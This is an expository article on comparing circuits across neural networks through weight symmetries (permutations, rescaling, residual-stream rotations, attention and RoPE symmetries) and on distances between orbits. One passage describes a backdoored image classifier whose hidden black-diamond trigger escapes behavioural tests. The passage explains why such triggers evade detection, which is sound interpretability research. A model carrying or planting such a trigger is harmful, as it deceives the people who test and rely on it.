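# Measuring the distance between circuits in different neural networks

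## Circuits, and how identical computations can have different weights

In mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computation, a circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Researchers who find a circuit in one network often want to know whether another network contains the same circuit or a similar one. Comparing the two networks' weights is not enough to answer this, because very different weights can carry out exactly the same computation.

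### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

A neural network turns an input, coded as a list of numbers, into an output through a series of steps called layers. In the simplest networks, each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the neurons produce are called activations, and they change with the input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

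Most language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it. A typical layer has a block of ordinary neurons, which works on one position at a time, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices, but the paper shows that its behaviour depends on two products of them. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines how strongly the head draws on each position in the text, and the OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what it copies from there.

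*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation. The nodes are components such as attention heads, or features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to some concept. The edges are the flow of information between them. In a simple case, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars. The neuron's incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

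The word "circuit" covers different kinds of objects. Some researchers look for a minimal set of heads and layers that reproduces a behaviour over a whole dataset. Others, as Barez and colleagues point out, trace how features interact to produce the answer to a single query. A distance that suits the first kind may make no sense for the second.

### The universality hypothesis

Much of the interest in comparing circuits comes from the conjecture, as Olah and colleagues put it, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen neurons that detect curves in four image networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), research on the idea for single neurons began earlier, when Li and colleagues found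 that many neurons in a network correlate highly with neurons in retrained versions of the same network.

Olah and colleagues suggested that if the universality conjecture held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) similarly argued that findings from small, easily studied networks carry over to large ones only if universality holds, and that otherwise effort should go into automated tools that work on the large models directly.

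Correlated neurons are weak evidence that two networks share a feature. A neuron that detects fur and a neuron that detects dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same photographs, even though they detect different features. For circuits, Olah and colleagues set a stricter test, which is to find analogous features over several layers of several models and show that the same weight structure connects them in each model. That test requires a rule for when two weight structures are the same, and preferably a number for how far apart they are when they differ.

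Without such a rule, even the universality hypothesis is hard to define. Chughtai and colleagues use strong universality to mean that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, and weak universality to mean that models share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Barez and colleagues instead call convergence on an algorithm weak universality and convergence on internal representations strong universality. The networks may also differ in training, size, architecture or the language they process, and *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate questions. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) seemed to be a counterexample to the hypothesis because they appeared to learn unrelated circuits, until *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined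 them and found that the hypothesis might be true after all.

### Swapping two neurons

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why raw weights mislead. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

3·relu(x1) + relu(2·x2).

The first hidden neuron has incoming weights (1, 0), so it responds to x1 alone. The second has incoming weights (0, 2). The output multiplies their activations by 3 and 1 and adds the results. If we swap the two neurons, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network computes relu(2·x2) + 3·relu(x1), which is the same sum in a different order.

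The usual distance between two lists of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The four incoming weights contribute 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10 to the sum, and the two outgoing weights contribute 4 + 4 = 8. The table shows the result alongside a third network, whose weights are all zero.

| Network | Into neuron 1 | Into neuron 2 | Output weights | Output for (1, 1) | Distance from original |
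|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 5 | √18 ≈ 4.24 |
| All zeros | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | √15 ≈ 3.87 |

By this measure a network that outputs zero whatever its input is closer to the original than an exact functional copy.

Such a reordering is called a permutation. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings, so a layer of ten has 3,628,800. Training starts from random weights, so nothing favours one ordering over another, and two training runs that reached the same solution would almost certainly order its neurons differently. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that comparing weights directly might still work within a single training run, where small updates do not shuffle the neurons. Direct comparison can fail between separately trained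 models.

Two sets of weights are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. A symmetry is a change to the weights, such as the swap, that leaves the network's function unchanged. The orbit of a set of weights contains every set of weights that can be reached from it by symmetries. If we consider only permutations, the orbit of the little network has two members, which are the first two rows of the table.

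All weight settings in an orbit compute the same function, but the known symmetries may not connect every pair of settings that do. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a single neuron, relu(a·x + b). It outputs zero for every x when a = 0 and b = 0, and also when a = 0 and b = −1. Neither reordering neurons nor rescaling weights, the two standard symmetries of ReLU networks, turns one setting into the other.

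A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between objects counted as the same, and is never longer than a route through a third object (the triangle inequality). The straight-line distance in the table meets these conditions, but only if two networks count as the same when all their corresponding weights are equal. To treat reordered networks as the same, we can measure the distance between orbits instead, by trying both orderings of the neurons and keeping the smaller distance. The original and swapped networks are then at distance 0, while the all-zero network stays at √15 from the original because reordering zeros changes nothing.

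### Rotating a hidden layer

Permutations are only part of the difficulty. Suppose the same network had no ReLU, so that its two layers were plain linear maps, one after the other. Its hidden layer then has no preferred coordinates. One can rotate the hidden vector as it leaves the first layer and rotate it back as it enters the second, and the two rotations cancel. In symbols, if W1 and W2 are the weight matrices and R is the rotation,

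(W2 R⁻¹)(R W1) = W2 W1.

For the input (1, −½), the hidden neurons receive the sums (1, −1), and the output weights (3, 1) combine them into 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2. Rotating both vectors counterclockwise by 45 degrees changes the sums to (√2, 0) and the output weights to (√2, 2√2). The output is still √2·√2 + 2√2·0 = 2. A half turn also leaves the output unchanged, but it flips the sign of every weight. The new weights are then 2√15 ≈ 7.75 away from the original ones, twice as far as the weights of the all-zero network.

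If we put the ReLU back, the rotation no longer cancels. In the original coordinates, relu(1, −1) = (1, 0), and the output is 3. After the rotation the vector is (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entries. Rotating back gives (1, −1), and the output is 2. The same change to the weights now changes the function, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and its effect depends on where the axes lie. A permutation still cancels because it only reorders the coordinates, without mixing them.

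Barez and colleagues describe the hidden layer of a transformer's neuron blocks as having a privileged basis, meaning that the individual axes matter to the computation. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would not change the model's behaviour (they leave aside the normalisation steps, most of which one can fold into neighbouring weights). A circuit that runs through heads and neurons therefore passes from one kind of space to the other. A comparison that ignores only permutations will miss circuits that match after a rotation, while one that ignores rotations everywhere will treat the two ReLU networks above, with outputs 3 and 2, as the same.

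Rotations of this kind occur in trained models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that the residual streams of nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, differed by rotations about as large as randomly chosen ones.

### Same outputs, same representation, same mechanism

So far, "the same" has meant computing the same function. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) separate measures that compare networks' outputs from measures that compare their internal activations, and warn that neither kind is sufficient by itself. Circuit researchers also ask whether two networks reach their outputs by the same steps.

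Sameness of outputs is the easiest kind of sameness to define. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. For large networks this is impossible to check in full, because a test covers only a finite sample of inputs, so agreement on a test set is a much weaker condition than functional equivalence. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off. They trained an image classifier to label any picture bearing a small black diamond as the digit 9. Measures based on behaviour miss the change if they are tested only on pictures without the diamond.

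Networks that compute the same function can have very different internal representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network. They could choose one whose hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, without changing the network's output on its training data. The function can also change while the hidden activations stay the same for every input, as happens when we change the output weights of the little ReLU network from (3, 1) to (−3, 1) and keep its first layer.

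This freedom has limits. Braun and colleagues found that, among the solutions with the smallest possible weights, the representation is unique up to rotation and reflection. Networks that must be robust to random changes in their weights also need representations that reflect the task, but robustness to noisy inputs doesn't require this. So when two trained networks have similar representations, the cause may be a shared pressure towards small or robust weights, as well as the shared task.

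Mechanism is the hardest of the three to pin down. Consider two ways to compute the larger of two numbers, a and b, with one hidden neuron and a direct path from input to output:

a + relu(b − a)  and  b + relu(a − b).

Both networks output 5 for the pair (5, 2). Each has only one hidden neuron, so there is nothing to reorder, and rescaling cannot turn b − a into a − b. The hidden neuron outputs 0 in the first network and 3 in the second, so removing it leaves the first network's output at 5 but changes the second's to 2. At a slightly coarser level, though, both networks do the same thing, which is to start with one number and add the amount, if any, by which the other exceeds it.

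Whether these are one mechanism or two depends on the purpose of the comparison, and researchers use different standards. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that when two systems are truly equal is a philosophical question, and they judge equality by function. In their view, the score should not depend on whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or many, or in one layer or several, so the two networks are the same. McCann requires more, including that removing a single component does the same damage in both networks, and by that standard they differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats circuits, representations and the high-level algorithm as separate levels of description, so two networks can match at one level and differ at another.

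The same choice arises in language models on a larger scale. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how models from several families judge which of two numbers is larger. In the Qwen family, a few attention heads write the relevant signal, while in other families the signal emerges much earlier and is spread over many components.

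## Which changes of weights leave a transformer's function unchanged

Changing one weight matrix usually changes what a transformer computes, unless a second matrix can undo the change. Whether it can depends on the operation between the two matrices. If there is none, as in the linear network above, the second matrix can undo any invertible change. With a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, it can undo only a few kinds of change. A transformer contains several such pairs of matrices with different operations between them, so its parts have different symmetries.

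### Feed-forward neurons

The block of ordinary neurons in a transformer layer, known as the feed-forward layer, computes W2 σ(W1 x). Here x is the vector it reads from the residual stream, W1 and W2 hold the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Suppose we multiply W1 by an invertible matrix A. The outgoing weights can compensate if some matrix B satisfies

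σ(Az) = B σ(z) for every vector z,

because then W2 B⁻¹ σ(A W1 x) = W2 σ(W1 x). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ. They calculated it for a range of functions. The table gives their results, with an entry for tanh from the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

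| Function σ | Changes that the outgoing weights can undo |
|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying each neuron by a positive number |
| GELU, sigmoid | Reordering only |
| tanh | Reordering, and flipping the sign of any neuron |
| A power of z, such as z² | Reordering, and multiplying each neuron by any nonzero number |

The entry for ReLU holds because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) when c is positive. In the network 3·relu(x1) + relu(2·x2), we can halve the second neuron's incoming weight and double its outgoing weight. The result, 3·relu(x1) + 2·relu(x2), is the same function. GELU, the smoothed version of ReLU used in GPT-2, lacks this property. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, which is more than double.

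ReLU allows nothing else. To see why, let z be −1 in coordinate j and zero elsewhere. Then relu(z) = 0, so relu(Az) must also be zero, which means that column j of A has no negative entries. Now let z be 1 in coordinate i, −1 in coordinate j and zero elsewhere. ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the output must be the same as if coordinate j had been zero, which means that relu(aᵢ − aⱼ) = aᵢ, where aᵢ and aⱼ are columns of A. Wherever aᵢ has a positive entry, aⱼ must therefore have a zero. So each row of A has at most one nonzero entry, and an invertible matrix of that form only reorders and rescales the neurons.

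Godfrey and colleagues tested the difference on a small image classifier with ReLU neurons. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. They also found that single neurons in a ReLU network respond to recognisable concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons do. This advantage disappears in networks without the activation function at that point, as we would expect if ReLU gives a layer its privileged basis.

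Some transformers have gated feed-forward layers, which allow rescaling even when σ would prevent it in an ordinary layer. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes these layers as multiplying σ(W1 x), entry by entry, with a second linear output W2 x, then applying a third matrix W3. Because W2 x does not pass through σ, we can multiply a neuron's row of W2 by any nonzero number and divide its column of W3 by the same number without changing the layer's output.

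### Attention heads

An attention head turns each stream vector x into three shorter vectors, a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The score that fixes how strongly position m draws on position n is the dot product of a query and a key:

(W_Q xₘ)ᵀ (W_K xₙ) = xₘᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xₙ.

The softmax function turns the scores for each position into positive coefficients that sum to 1. The head multiplies each vector W_O W_V xₙ by its coefficient and adds the results to the stream. The head's weights therefore affect its output only through the two products introduced earlier, the QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K and the OV matrix W_O W_V.

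Nothing nonlinear stands between the two factors of either product. For any invertible matrices M and N, we can therefore make these replacements without changing the head's output:

W_Q → M W_Q, W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K, W_V → N W_V, W_O → W_O N⁻¹.

Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves a transformer's function unchanged. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists only rotations for the query-key pair, because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys, and only a rotation then preserves their dot products. If the keys are instead multiplied by the inverse transpose of the matrix applied to the queries, any invertible matrix preserves them.

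The order of the heads in a layer also makes no difference, because their outputs are added together. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a head can be split into two heads with the same QK matrix, as long as their OV matrices add up to the original head's. A ReLU neuron can be split in a similar way. Splitting changes the number of components, so it connects networks of different sizes, whereas the other symmetries connect weight settings of a single architecture.

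### The completeness theorem for attention

Reordering heads and changing coordinates inside them leaves an attention layer's function alone, but other changes might do so too. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that, for almost all weights, there are no others. Their theorem compares two attention layers of the same shape under these conditions:

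- The queries, keys and values are no longer than the stream vector.
- Every QK and OV matrix has the highest rank that the head's width allows, so no head wastes any of its dimensions.
- Within each layer, all the QK matrices are different.

If two such layers give the same output for every sequence of every length, then some reordering of the heads, with suitable matrices M and N for each head, turns one layer's weights into the other's.

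The proof starts from the independence of heads. If the outputs of several heads with different QK matrices sum to zero on every input, then all their OV matrices are zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting the outputs of one layer's heads from those of the other gives zero on every input. A head whose QK matrix had no match in the other layer would therefore need an OV matrix of zero, which the rank condition forbids. So the heads pair off with equal QK matrices, and the OV matrices in each pair must also be equal. When two pairs of full-rank factors have the same product, an invertible matrix always relates them.

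The rank and distinctness conditions are both necessary. Two heads with the same QK matrix attend to the same positions in the same proportions, so part of one head's OV matrix can be moved to the other without changing the layer's output. If a head's OV matrix is zero, its QK matrix can be anything. Random initial weights avoid both cases with probability one, but training can bring a head close to either. When a head's OV matrix is nearly zero, large changes to its QK matrix barely affect the output, yet by the theorem the altered layer computes a different function. The theorem covers only exact equality, so it doesn't measure how far apart two heads are.

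### Rotary position encoding

The calculation so far leaves out the position of each word in the text. Older transformers include it by adding a position-dependent vector to each input. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not change the symmetries, because adding a fixed vector at each position only relabels the possible inputs.

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position, with a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions. If R is the rotation for that distance, the score is

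(W_Q xₘ)ᵀ R (W_K xₙ).

R is now between the query and key matrices, so M must satisfy Mᵀ R (M⁻¹)ᵀ = R for every distance, and most invertible matrices do not. For example, in a single pair of coordinates, the query might be (1, 0) and the key (0, 1). If M doubles the query's first coordinate and halves its second, with the opposite change to the key, the vectors become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their dot product is still 0. But at a distance where RoPE rotates the key a quarter turn clockwise, onto the first axis, M changes the score from 1 to 4.

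The changes that survive are those that commute with all the rotations. Tran and colleagues proved that these consist of an independent rotation and scaling for each pair of coordinates,

( a −b )
( b  a ),

where a and b are not both zero. Under rank and distinctness conditions like those of the earlier theorem, these changes, together with head permutations and the unrestricted value-output changes, are the only symmetries of attention with RoPE. For a head of width 64, the continuous freedom in the query-key pair falls from 64² = 4,096 directions to 64, two for each of the 32 pairs.

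RoPE also means that the QK matrix alone doesn't determine where a head attends. In the example, M leaves W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged but quadruples an attention score. A comparison of heads in Llama or Qwen has to consider all the matrices W_Qᵀ R W_K, one for each distance between tokens. A comparison that uses only the QK matrix can treat heads that behave differently as the same.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same groups for attention with and without RoPE. They call the set of symmetries the "gauge group", a term from physics. In their tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changes from the group preserved the outputs up to rounding error, while changes from outside it produced large errors.

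### Rotating the residual stream

When Elhage and colleagues observed that one can rotate the residual stream, they left aside the normalisation step that most transformers apply before a layer reads it. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation Q preserves a vector's length, so the divisor stays the same, and

RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x).

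Ashkboos and colleagues used this property to compress language models. They rotated the stream until some of its coordinates carried little information, and then deleted those coordinates. Their proof that the rotation itself is harmless follows a vector through the network. We replace the embedding matrix W_E, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into the first stream vector, with Q W_E. Every stream vector now starts out as Qx. RMSNorm passes the rotation on, and each matrix that reads the stream has an extra factor Q⁻¹ that removes it:

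W_Q → W_Q Q⁻¹, W_K → W_K Q⁻¹, W_V → W_V Q⁻¹, W1 → W1 Q⁻¹.

The heads and neurons therefore receive exactly the numbers they received before. The matrices that write to the stream rotate their results to match:

W_O → Q W_O, W2 → Q W2.

A layer that used to add z to x now adds Qz to Qx, which gives Q(x + z). The same happens in every layer. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, includes a factor of Q⁻¹ that removes the rotation.

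All the layers must share one rotation because each layer's result is added to x. If the result were in different coordinates, the sum would mix two coordinate systems. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) note in *ARO* that without the direct path that carries x forward, each layer could pass its output to the next in a different rotation. In an untrained transformer with about a million parameters, they also found that one shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged, whereas a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them considerably.

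A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 continuous directions, one for each pair of axes. (A d × d matrix has d² entries, and the condition QᵀQ = I imposes d(d + 1)/2 independent equations on them.) The next table counts the directions for a model with 12 layers, a stream of width 768, 12 heads of width 64 in each layer, and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer.

| Part | Allowed change | Continuous directions in the whole model |
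|---|---|---|
| GELU neurons | Reordering | 0 |
| ReLU neurons, if used instead | Reordering and positive rescaling | 36,864 |
| Heads within a layer | Reordering | 0 |
| Query-key pairs without RoPE | Any invertible matrix per head | 589,824 |
| Query-key pairs with RoPE | Rotation and scaling of each coordinate pair | 9,216 |
| Value-output pairs | Any invertible matrix per head | 589,824 |
| Residual stream | One shared rotation | 294,528 |

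Without RoPE, the query-key and value-output rows add up to 1,179,648. This agrees with Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters.

### LayerNorm and learned gains

GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before dividing by their standard deviation. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. For example, it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which no rotation changes. If we first rotate (1, 1) by 45 degrees to (0, √2), subtracting the mean gives (−√2/2, √2/2), so the order of the two operations matters.

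Ashkboos and colleagues get round this by moving the subtraction. Removing the mean is a linear operation, so it can happen when a layer writes to the stream instead of when the next layer reads it. One multiplies the embedding matrix and every writing matrix by

I − (1/d) 11ᵀ,

where 1 is the vector of all ones. The stream then always has mean zero. LayerNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, and adds a learned offset. Both steps are linear or constant, and one can fold them into the matrices and biases that read the result. What remains between the layers is RMSNorm, up to a constant factor, and the rotation argument applies.

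Gong and colleagues found that rotating a LayerNorm transformer without this rewriting changed its predictions very little, but their test network was untrained, so the result may not carry over to trained models. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) flipped the signs of randomly chosen stream coordinates in GPT-2, which is a rotation if the term includes reflections. The model's output scores changed by as much as 105.8. When Sweeney applied changes that each architecture allows, the scores of seven models changed by at most about a ten-thousandth.

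Sweeney's main result concerns models that keep their gains as separate numbers. Most RMSNorm models have gains too, and a general rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. The only coordinate changes that then leave the function unchanged are permutations with any choice of sign flips. With LayerNorm, the signs must all flip together or not at all, because flipping only some would change the mean. A rotation among coordinates whose gains agreed in every layer could still leave the function unchanged, but Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

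This is consistent with the rotation symmetry, because folding the gains into the neighbouring matrices gives a model that has the same function and can rotate freely. The smaller group matters for anything stored coordinate by coordinate, such as a list of a model's most important stream coordinates. Sweeney showed the effect of choosing the wrong group, using a small set of weight changes trained to make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of film reviews. After a known relabelling of the stream, the transferred changes gave an accuracy of 0.944, compared with 0.945 originally. When the transfer ignored the sign flips, accuracy fell to 0.523, no better than the model without the weight changes. For circuits, the choice of group depends on whether the comparison treats the gains as part of the mechanism or as a detail of how the weights are stored.

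### Where permutations and rotations meet

Consider a circuit in which a head writes to the stream and a neuron in a later layer reads what it wrote. In a functionally equivalent copy of the network, the head may have a different number, the neuron may sit at a different place in its layer, and the vector that passes between them may point in a different direction. If P is the permutation of the neurons in a layer, the allowed changes combine as

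W1 → P W1 Q⁻¹ and W2 → Q W2 P⁻¹.

Each MLP matrix has a permutation P on its neuron side and a rotation Q on its stream side. P can differ from layer to layer, but Q must be the same in every layer. The rotation also changes the QK and OV matrices. These matrices don't depend on the choice of basis inside each head, but they still take stream vectors as input, so they become Q(W_Qᵀ W_K)Q⁻¹ and Q(W_O W_V)Q⁻¹. Two heads that perform the same function can therefore have QK matrices with quite different entries.

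Some products of weight matrices remove the rotation. If a neuron writes the vector (1, 0) and a later neuron reads with the weights (1, 0), the connection between them has strength 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (√½, √½), and the strength is still ½ + ½ = 1. In general, multiplying one layer's W2 by a later layer's W1 cancels Q and leaves only the permutations at the two ends. A product that runs from the input tokens through one head's OV matrix to the output tokens is completely fixed, because the vocabulary has a fixed order. But these products describe only direct connections, not paths that pass through another neuron or a softmax. Comparing longer circuits requires finding the permutations and the rotation together, which the alignment algorithms discussed later try to do.

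These symmetries may not relate separately trained models. McCann found that the residual streams of separate training runs differ by rotations, but could not match the weights, even after searching over head and neuron permutations, rotations inside heads, rescalings of neurons and a rotation of the stream. McCann attributes this to each component having several weight settings with the same input-output behaviour. The known symmetries may not link all of those settings.

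### What is proved for whole networks

The completeness results cover single components. The two theorems above apply to attention. For feed-forward networks, Sweeney cites Sussmann's 1992 theorem that reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. No equally simple statement can hold for ReLU, as the earlier example of a neuron that always outputs zero shows.

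Joining components preserves each one's symmetries, as long as those symmetries are compatible at the residual stream. Joining them may also create new symmetries. In 2024, Tran and colleagues combined head symmetries with neuron permutations for a whole transformer block, in a simplified version without the direct path around each layer. They showed that these changes preserve the block's function, but not that they are the only ones that do. The 2026 paper on RoPE states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has fully characterised the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

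Wang and Wang give a formula for the full model, and *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), which builds on their work, describes their account as complete for standard architectures. The formula is a product of one group per layer, so each layer changes independently. But a rotation of the stream has to be the same everywhere, so the formula is complete at most for a stream with fixed coordinates. Wang and Wang's companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), also treats the feed-forward weights as unaffected by the attention symmetries.

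LayerNorm creates a symmetry that no theorem about attention in isolation covers. Without its gains and offset, LayerNorm's output always has mean zero. Adding the same number to every weight that computes a given query coordinate from this output therefore leaves the coordinate unchanged, because the number multiplies the sum of the output's entries, which is zero. The change does alter the QK matrix, so the two attention layers are different functions under the completeness theorem. They do differ on arbitrary inputs, but they agree on every input they receive inside the transformer.

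## What a distance between circuits has to satisfy

For the two-neuron network, we measured the distance between orbits by trying both orderings of the neurons and keeping the smaller distance. The same method works for any symmetries that preserve the distances between weight settings. Permutations and rotations preserve these distances, but rescaling doesn't. Attention heads can be rescaled even in networks whose neurons can't.

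### The smallest distance after alignment

Let d(X, Y) be the ordinary distance between two weight settings, and let G be the set of symmetries we want to ignore. The distance between the two orbits is

D(X, Y) = the smallest value of d(X, TY) over all T in G.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) proved that D is a metric between orbits under two conditions. First, G must be a group, meaning that combining two symmetries in G, or reversing one, gives another symmetry in G. Second, each T must preserve distances, so that d(TX, TY) = d(X, Y). The paper compares activations, but its proof works for any objects with a metric.

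D is zero exactly when X = TY for some T in G, which means that X and Y lie in the same orbit. (A smallest value always exists for permutations, because there are finitely many, and for rotations, because they form a closed and bounded set.)

D is also the same in both directions. Applying T⁻¹ to both settings gives d(X, TY) = d(T⁻¹X, Y), and as T runs through the group, so does T⁻¹. Aligning Y to X therefore gives the same minimum as aligning X to Y.

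For the triangle inequality, take a third setting Z. Let S be the symmetry that best aligns Z to X, and T the one that best aligns Y to Z. Their combination ST is in G, though it may not be the best way to align Y to X. So

D(X, Y) ≤ d(X, STY) ≤ d(X, SZ) + d(SZ, STY) = d(X, SZ) + d(Z, TY) = D(X, Z) + D(Z, Y).

The first equality holds because S preserves distances. The triangle inequality matters when researchers sort many networks into groups. If two networks are each within 1 of a third, they are at most 2 apart, so a group built around the third network cannot contain two very different networks.

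*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) applies the construction to the weights of tanh networks with one hidden layer. These networks have two kinds of symmetry, reordering neurons and flipping signs, and both preserve distances. By Sussmann's theorem, two networks without redundant neurons are then at distance zero exactly when they compute the same function.

### Rescaling breaks the construction

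A ReLU neuron with a positive incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v computes uv·relu(x), so its strength is the product uv. For every positive t, the weights (t, 1/t) give a strength of 1 and the weights (t, 2/t) give a strength of 2. The distance between these two settings is 1/t, which is 1 when t = 1 and 0.001 when t = 1,000. It has no smallest value and approaches zero as t grows, even though the second neuron always outputs twice as much as the first. The same happens with (t, c/t) for any number c, so this method would put all neurons with positive incoming weights at distance zero from each other.

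Aligning only one of the neurons doesn't help, because the distance still depends on the arbitrary scale at which we store the other. If we store the neuron of strength 1 as (1, 1), the nearest setting with strength 2 is (√2, √2), about 0.59 away. If we store it as (10, 0.1), the nearest such setting is at most 0.1 away.

With more inputs and outputs, the triangle inequality fails as well. Consider three neurons whose nonzero weights are all 1:

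- A reads the first input and writes to the first output.
- B reads the first input and writes to the second output.
- C reads the second input and writes to the second output.

A and B differ only in their outgoing weights, which we can make as small as we like by enlarging the incoming ones. B and C differ only in their incoming weights, which we can shrink by enlarging the outgoing ones. Both distances are therefore zero. A and C differ in both sets of weights, and shrinking one set enlarges the other, so the distance between A and C never falls below 2.

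Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) considered taking the smallest distance over all rescalings, but objected that it may be hard to compute (*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*). The examples above show that this smallest distance would not be a metric even if it were computed exactly.

Transformers with GELU neurons have the same problem in their attention heads, where we can multiply the value matrix by t and divide the output matrix by t. François and Ravera describe functionally distinct models as points in a quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. Such a space exists for any group of symmetries, but the ordinary distance between weights gives a metric on it only in some cases, such as when the symmetries preserve distances.

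### Products, normalised weights and canonical forms

One remedy is to compare quantities that rescaling doesn't change, such as the product uv. Another is to rescale every network to a common standard before comparing. Gonon and colleagues do this by giving each hidden neuron incoming weights of total size 1. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, describe a different method, equi-normalisation, which chooses the rescaling that makes a norm of the weights as small as possible. For the neurons of strength 1 and 2, the results are:

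| Method | What it compares | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance over all rescalings | (t, 1/t) and (t, 2/t) for large t | 0 |
| Products | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Incoming weight set to 1 | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | (1, 1) and (√2, √2) | 0.59 |

The last three methods all distinguish the neurons, but they give different distances, and the two functions don't determine which distance is correct.

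Normalising can also exaggerate differences between neurons that barely matter. Suppose two neurons have outgoing weight 1 and incoming weights (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001). Both have almost no effect on the output. Scaling their incoming weights to length 1 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.41 apart, although the products of the original incoming and outgoing weights differ by only 0.0014.

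For deeper ReLU networks, Gonon and colleagues multiply the weights along each path from input to output, then add up the absolute differences between the two networks' products. If corresponding weights have the same signs, this path distance limits how much the outputs can differ. When no input entry is larger than 1 in absolute value, the total difference in the outputs is at most the path distance.

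The condition on signs is necessary. The functions relu(x) and −relu(−x) have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the product of the weights is 1 for both, but at x = 1 their outputs are 1 and 0.

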